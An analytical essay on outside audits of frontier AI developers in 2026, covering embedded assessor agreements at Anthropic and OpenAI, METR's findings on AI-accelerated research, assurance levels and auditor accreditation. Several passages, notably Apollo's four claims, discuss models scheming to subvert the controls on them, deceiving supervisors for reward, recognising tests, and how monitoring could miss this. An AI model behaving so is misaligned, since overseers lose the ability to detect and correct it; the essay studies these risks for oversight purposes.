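On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed embedded assessors as the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. The negotiations that followed were mostly about what reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic reportedly became more flexible. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

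Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. It has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access later. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

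OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's, and a dash marks a term the coverage leaves out.

| Arrangement | Access | Team and duration | Staff interviews | Redactions and disputes | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | — | — | — | Only with Anthropic's approval |
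| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | — | — | Anthropic may redact; the assessor may object publicly | No approval needed |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Six people; duration — | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Anthropic may redact narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly without revealing the content | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or company practices |
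| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses the staff | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Two reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | — | — | — |
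| OpenAI and Transluce | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance | — | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance | — | — |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition | — | — | — | Some lessons, as the work proceeds |

The four OpenAI assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It has also agreed in outline to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs after training to see whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's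 own researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably thinks it looks like contract work. It is closer to a first-party review than to a third-party audit, as ordinary auditors define those terms.

Anthropic's lowest tier has a similar problem. Clubic reports that the company has set four requirements for embedded assessment: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. An assessor who needs Anthropic's approval to publish does not meet the last requirement.

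METR's access also has a gap that could matter. Anthropic normally withholds model architecture because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used its knowledge of the architecture to conclude that the models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which is a large part of why it thought that monitoring the written reasoning would work. If Anthropic changed its architecture, METR would need to know before it could repeat that conclusion.

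Neither company has described a neutral referee for disputes over redactions. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can complain in public, but readers can't judge the complaint because they can't see the missing passage. Complaining may still deter Anthropic from over-redacting, especially if METR does it rarely. A third party with permission to read the disputed passage would be better.

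### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement has the most clearly defined task. The company studies scheming, but for this work it uses a narrower question, which is whether models ever try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

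1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company's own staff were using it.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

These claims are close to being audit criteria, since evidence can contradict each of them. To check the first, Apollo can search the training tasks for cases in which a model earned a reward by deceiving its supervisors. OpenAI has agreed to provide training data and records of changes made during training, which an outsider testing a finished model would never see. Apollo's first report will cover the first claim, and its second will cover the other three.

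The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. The absence of attempted subversion in OpenAI's logs is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught an attempt. The second claim is open to doubt because a model may recognise that it is being tested. An assessor with good evidence for three of the claims would therefore still have reason to worry if the evidence on detection were poor.

Apollo wrote in its proposal that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "would be detectable". The change may be accidental, but OpenAI's version is easier to satisfy, because a suspicious passage is still detectable if it sits unread in a log for three months. Apollo should state in its reports which version it tested.

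Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

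Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it tells the assessor. It also protects the company from a report based on gossip. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo meets and then decides which of their statements to confirm, so it has two chances to withhold an unfavourable fact that was never written down. Private interviews with staff the assessor picks, closer to what METR requested in October, would partly solve this problem.

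### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The fullest public example of deep access began in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, and METR thought that the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions made the answers nearly useless for judging overall risk. The review could not itself establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

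Anthropic then let METR examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The answers affect safety because faster improvement leaves less time to prepare for each new danger.

METR received most of the data it requested. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The parties had fixed the scope of the interviews beforehand, excluding particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

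In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The best public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

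Access to unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models not yet on sale. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. This is good evidence that outsiders need the same access as staff.

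METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic was working at about twice its old pace with AI and would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, since respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

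METR found no clear sign of anything that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

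The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible obstacles. METR could disclose how much access it had, that material had been redacted, and whether a finding depended on that material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

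The redactions made some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can still examine the trend in the index and judge whether 1.9 is a sensible estimate, but they have to take the finding about obstacles on trust, even though the assessor is not fully confident in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

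Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a precise account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a safety report that accelerated the whole industry would defeat its own purpose. But both reasons would justify removing the same passages, so readers can't tell which reason led Anthropic to remove any particular passage.

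Anthropic did let METR publish an unflattering finding. METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It is less clear that a finding that threatened the business would have been left unredacted. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of very fast progress was unlikely to be bad news for investors.

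METR did not formally judge its results against a criterion. One possible criterion is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's public safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood. If the company and an outside reader disagree, the evidence that would settle the matter is probably redacted. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full report.

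McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded arrangement announced in October, whose terms limit redactions to narrow categories. The new terms are better as written, but Anthropic included training methods and computing power among the secrets it gave as reasons for limiting disclosure, and much of the November evidence concerned those subjects. If the assessment were repeated under the new terms, many of the same pages might still be redacted.

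### Small teams, narrow scope and the September pledge

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison with banking works against Anthropic, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Because the six researchers receive as many documents as an employee does, Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave something important unread.

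He is probably right about a general audit of the company. Assessors can use AI to get through more material, but researchers who did so in the Hugging Face investigation found that the AI's analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Hiring more people is also difficult. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described a struggle to recruit enough researchers. A developer could therefore offer more places for researchers than the assessors can fill.

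A small team can do much more with a narrow question. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will spend two person-years examining four claims about subversion. The July pilot at OpenAI had two people for about three weeks. Apollo's team might well reach a useful conclusion about whether training rewarded deception, though it could say little about whether OpenAI protects its model weights from thieves.

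Narrow scope has its own drawback, which is clearest in METR's work at OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October, which aimed to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents. METR will study only the largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run and the agreed access, it can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The choice of run is sensible, but the assessment could miss a fault that arose in a smaller run or in how staff used the finished model, so a good result would not be a verdict on OpenAI as a whole.

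The complaint about broken promises is stronger. Altman committed OpenAI to "employee-like access" in September. In November the company offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment team and choose which staff they meet, and that each assessor has different terms. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Employees face some restrictions too, but they can usually ask a colleague about a strange result.

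OpenAI replies that this is a first phase and that deeper arrangements will follow. It also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may be keeping the accord, and is glad that it chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to. He still concludes that the agreements do not meet the September commitment, which seems correct on the published terms.

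Apollo had asked for more access than it got. On 29 September it wrote that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without adequate access, resources and influence on decisions. Seven weeks later it announced an agreement that gives it access to selected models and staff for four months. Apollo is honest about the compromise. It calls the project a pilot and will list the questions it could not assess. A long list would be useful evidence of how far the terms fell short.

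Assessors' influence on decisions is the least developed part of all these arrangements. None of the reported terms obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a release, stop a training run or correct a fault when an assessor finds a problem. After the July pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their summary in October.

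## The case for accredited auditors and common standards

Suppose two developers sell models to hospitals. One pays a firm to spend a week reading its safety policy and interviewing two managers, while the other lets specialists spend four months repeating its tests. Both can say they passed an independent audit, and a hospital may have no way to tell how the audits differed. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, each on different terms, show how easily this could happen. Advocates of accreditation want shared criteria for audits, qualifications for auditors, and a body that checks the auditors' work.

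Some of these advocates already audit technology companies, including Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could accept a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. The timetable could also allow an auditor to start work before its client has settled what the controls must achieve. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with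 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), co-founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier developers "effective and universal". AVERI launched in January 2026 alongside the 48-author proposal that introduced the AI Assurance Levels.

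AVERI and its co-authors found that most outside evaluators in 2025 had the same access as ordinary users and usually examined models, not the companies behind them. They worry most about what they call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. Each part of a system might pass its own test, for instance, while the assembled system is dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when software splits the work into many innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but its weights poorly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the public safeguards.

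### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how many such errors they can rule out. Higher levels need more time, deeper access and better tools. A safety case, one kind of evidence, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The readiness dates are the co-authors' estimates from January 2026, and the last two depend on large investments starting soon.

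| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews about governance | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
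| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; records of computing power and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; interviews across departments; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
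| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full logs and training data; the right to examine any system or decision | Automated monitoring; research on the models' internals; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
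| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate audit teams; tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly, but still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. An audit at either level can catch mistakes but is much less likely to catch fraud.

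Suppose the lead developer in the four-partner project made a special version of its model for one hospital chain and never tested it. An AAL-2 auditor might find the version in a sample of release records if somebody had just forgotten the test, but would probably miss it if managers had removed it from the records. At AAL-3 the auditor could use compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. Any significant training or use of the hidden version would then show up as computing power that couldn't be matched to any listed model.

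Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a reader who suspects the company could corrupt the monitoring itself. AVERI and its co-authors designed AAL-4 for such readers, for example rival governments that want to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement. They consider AAL-4 infeasible with present technology.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By these estimates, AAL-2 audits of all six companies that signed the accord would cost at least about $6 million, which the companies could easily afford.

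### What level the 2026 engagements reached

The scale combines an audit's depth with its breadth, which makes real engagements hard to place. An assessor can study one question in depth and learn almost nothing about the rest of the company. The placements here are rough because they are based on published terms, durations and team sizes.

AVERI and its co-authors counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 seems to be at or slightly above that level. METR had more access to unreleased models than AAL-1 requires, but it saw only selected non-public information. The pilot at OpenAI that summer is harder to classify, because access to internal code suggests a higher level, but the visit was short and covered a narrow subject.

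METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed used evidence typical of AAL-2, including internal records and staff interviews. However, it was not an AAL-2 audit, because METR measured only how fast the company was improving its models, not whether it had kept its safety promises.

Apollo's access to training data and unreleased models could raise its four-month project at OpenAI to AAL-2, at least for the four claims about subversion, unless OpenAI withholds too much. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3 because METR's researchers have much of the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. It falls short because an AAL-3 auditor would have white-box access to every model and the right to examine anything, while Anthropic normally withholds model architecture. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

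None of these engagements combined AAL-2 methods with a broad examination of a company's practices. The January estimate that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 may have been right about the techniques, but the companies had not agreed to such an audit on any published terms.

### A standardised audit, from contract to public summary

Suppose the lead developer commissions an AAL-2 audit of its promise to test models before release. Under the proposal by AVERI and its co-authors, the contract would name a lead auditor who answers for the whole audit, including work by subcontractors such as a biosecurity laboratory. It would also set the scope, criteria and access, and the fee would not depend on the result. The lead auditor could not own shares in the developer. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already includes some of these terms. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts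 of interest, including financial dependence on the client.

The auditor would write down the questions, measurements and pass criteria before testing began, but could widen the inquiry if something unexpected came up.

The tests would run in a secure environment where the developer can't watch them. The developer would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, since a model trained on the questions can pass without being any safer. The auditor could also plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model recognises that text, somebody has probably broken the promise.

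The auditor would then repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read the release checklists and ask engineers what happened on the day of each release. If the developer refused access without an adequate reason, the auditor would count the refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its records. Without this rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

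Next, the developer would see the draft findings. Suppose the draft reports that nobody tested the March version before doctors used it, and the developer produces a log of a test two days before release. The auditor checks the log and, if it is genuine, corrects the finding. If the developer argues only that the missing test was unimportant, the auditor can record the objection and leave the finding unchanged. The final record would include the developer's responses where appropriate, so readers can see what the developer disputed and how the auditor answered. An arbitrator would settle any disputes the two could not resolve.

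The final report would state the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. The auditor would also sign a statement that the public summary is fair, and could refuse to sign if they thought the redactions misleading. That would improve on the pilot at OpenAI, where the researchers could not independently disclose redactions.

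### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get one kind of accredited AI audit, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. It covers topics such as risk, data quality, security, ethics and the checking of algorithms. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if it passes.

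A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers certification bodies. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to supplement its general rules for certifiers of management systems. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers are competent, so auditors are checked as well as the companies they audit. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market, which helps explain why certifiers need special competence rules.

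The final draft of the standard, from ISO (2025), sets strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop certifiers from assessing their own work. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not conduct their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or an "assessment". During an audit, it may point out possible improvements but may not recommend specific solutions.

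The draft also requires certifiers to define what their auditors must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. An audit team can meet these requirements by combining its members' skills. The time a certifier must spend on an audit depends partly on how many people at the client work on the AI life cycle. This measure suits most companies but fits frontier AI less well, because a small group can train a very dangerous model.

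An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation and does not establish that any particular model is safe. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate scheme under other standards. If the testing contractor had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the developer could infer that the contractor had a process for managing risks and that an outsider had examined it, but not that the test machines were offline that week. Similarly, a hospital could not learn from the lead developer's certificate how often the model gives dangerous medical advice.

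An ISO certificate is still useful for choosing partners. A contractor without any process for tracking its test machines is unlikely to notice when one goes online, and an accredited certifier can find that the process is missing without seeing any model outputs. The certificate has no fixed place on the AAL scale, however, because the two measure different things.

### What developers promise about audits in their safety frameworks

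Auditors need something definite to audit against. Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they intend to find and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and a reason for every score. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

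The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which in other industries gives the board a check on managers under commercial pressure. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it received 75%. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role.

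These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents may not reflect what companies do, and that the scoring checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with an excellent internal audit team would score zero if its framework never mentioned the team, while another could score well by promising quarterly audits it never held. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers have given outsiders little to check, but weak evidence about which developer is safest.

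It also helps to distinguish following a procedure from controlling a risk. Under the SaferAI benchmark, developers should pair a measure of danger with a measure of how well their safeguards work. For example, a developer might require its safeguards to block 99.9% of requests for help making a certain weapon once a model can guide a beginner through half the steps. An auditor could then attack the safeguards and count how many requests get through. If the framework requires only that a committee review the results and take appropriate measures, an auditor could confirm that the committee met on schedule and kept full minutes even if the safeguards blocked only 60% of requests.

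Most frameworks are too vague to audit well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development. Accrediting auditors would not solve this problem, because even a skilled auditor cannot establish whether a company kept a promise to consider something.

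A common standard could solve part of the problem. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Standard-setters could begin by making these practices the minimum, because a developer could not easily call a practice impossible when a rival had already committed to it.

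### Accrediting auditors, and checking their work

AVERI and its co-authors propose an accreditation programme with several grades. The basic grade would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (the study of whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions). Firms would earn accreditation through qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so academics and newcomers could take part.

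The proposal would place auditors under a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere, to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that inspects audits, publishes its analysis of the market and sets standards, subject to final government approval. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Because it would not be a government agency, it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. To limit the influence of any one government or industry, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

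The inspections are probably the most valuable part of this plan. A qualification shows that auditors know the methods, but only checks on completed work can show whether they apply them carefully. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If one accredited team called the lead developer's safeguards strong and another found serious gaps, the public would learn something important about how reliable the whole system is.

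A board with these powers would need legislation, which could take years. AVERI and its co-authors suggest that, until then, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay independent groups to publish regular reviews of how many competent auditors exist and how good their audits are. Such reviews might embarrass a careless auditor, but nobody could stop that auditor from working.

Many who call for these rules would profit from them. Desai's article states that Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance she discusses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a practising auditor, argues openly that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. AVERI is a non-profit, but its funders include the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute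 for independent AI safety audits*. AIUC has its own certification, AIUC-1, which the US accountants' body AICPA now offers together with a standard security examination. AVERI has also accepted donations from staff at leading AI companies.

The advocates' interests don't make their argument wrong, since anyone can read the accord and see that it doesn't define an auditor. Those interests matter more when they propose particular qualifications, because an established firm benefits from requirements that it meets and its smaller competitors don't. Desai does ask for several things that would burden firms like hers, including independent reviews of their work and disclosure of their commercial ties, and she wants standards that small developers can afford. A requirement that only large accounting firms could meet would deserve more suspicion.

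### Checklists, early standards and scarce experts

Common standards can turn an audit into a checklist, because companies that know exactly what an auditor will measure have a reason to improve the measurement and neglect the underlying danger. If the standard lists 200 dangerous questions, a developer can train its model to refuse those and no others. AVERI and its co-authors acknowledge that financial auditors, too, sometimes concentrate on procedure and miss larger problems, even after the reforms that followed Enron.

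They propose standardising the aims and process of an audit while letting auditors choose many of the tests. Security testers already work this way when they search a network for weaknesses that nobody listed in advance. AIUC and the accountants likewise add quarterly technical tests of AI agents to an ordinary examination of controls. However, two auditors may get different results because they chose different tests, and differences between audits were the original complaint. It seems best to use a fixed set of tests to compare companies and also let auditors search freely for anything those tests miss.

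Another worry is that officials will lock in standards before anyone knows which ones work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord for letting developers choose an auditor that has no government licence, arguing that this avoids the usual faults of licensing and leaves room to adapt. This is a fair point about test methods, because standards bodies often take years to revise a text and AI models can change greatly in a few months. AVERI and its co-authors admit that nobody yet agrees on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit.

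The argument is weaker when applied to the auditors. Cato expects the developer's claims to face scrutiny from a "specialized, knowledgeable, and highly technical entity", but the accord does nothing to ensure that the auditor fits this description. Rules on disclosing conflicts, stating the scope and reporting refused access will not go out of date when the next model appears. Standard-setters could adopt those rules now and leave the choice of tests open until there is more experience. They should adopt them before the market grows much larger, because firms that have built a business on loose terms will resist tighter ones.

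The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve with standards, and strict ones could make it worse. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. In finance, auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily exceed that limit. AVERI and its co-authors concede that AI may need a higher one. They would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor, and train university researchers to fill some of the gap.

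Legal risk could shrink the supply of auditors further. A small auditor that publishes a damaging report could face a lawsuit from a company thousands of times its size, and might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. AVERI and its co-authors propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 instead requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. If the same rule applied to audits of frontier developers, a large accounting firm could probably meet it, but a non-profit with thirty researchers might not.

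Politics may also limit the choice of auditors. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials in the Trump administration distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate frontier models because of their ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Accreditation could help, since a published test of competence gives officials a reason to accept auditors whose opinions they dislike. But a government with the final say over the standards could also write them to exclude such auditors.

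## The case for audits required by law, and the case for voluntary ones

Companies can agree to outside audits quickly, without waiting for a law. The six US companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 are due to hire external auditors by the end of the year. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026), but the requirement does not start until January 2028. Developers release new models every few months, so a year's delay could leave several generations without an audit.

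Voluntary arrangements also leave room to experiment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) are mostly critical of such arrangements, but they accept that these let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. A company that faces a fine after a bad audit has a reason to choose the narrowest audit the law allows, while one that volunteers for an audit has less to lose by inviting assessors to look for faults nobody has thought of.

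Methods for auditing frontier AI are still immature, and a statute could keep a poor one in use for years. If a legislature had written the common practice of 2025 into law, it would have required a test of each model's final checkpoint. Apollo Research now considers testing at that stage too late, but developers would still have to pay for it, and auditors would have less time for better tests.

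This last argument is stronger against a detailed law than a general one. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing might stay relevant much longer than rules about how to build a model.

### What the six companies promised

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which is one page long. Each company promised four layers of control:

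1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

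The third layer is less demanding than it looks, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The auditor assesses whether they "are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the company intends to review one conversation in 10,000 and does so, the auditor could give a favourable answer without judging whether that is enough. The words "auditor or evaluator" also seem to let a company hire someone who only tests models.

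The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not require companies to publish the audit reports.

CNA reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines is for a finished audit, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing has begun.

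### A promise that costs little to break

Suppose an auditor hired under the accord finds a serious fault two weeks before a launch. The company could delay, or it could keep the report private, launch on time and hire a more agreeable auditor next year. The second choice would break its commitment, but perhaps nobody outside the company would know. A rival that delayed its own launch would lose customers to this company. Advocates of legislation want to remove this advantage by giving every developer the same legal duty.

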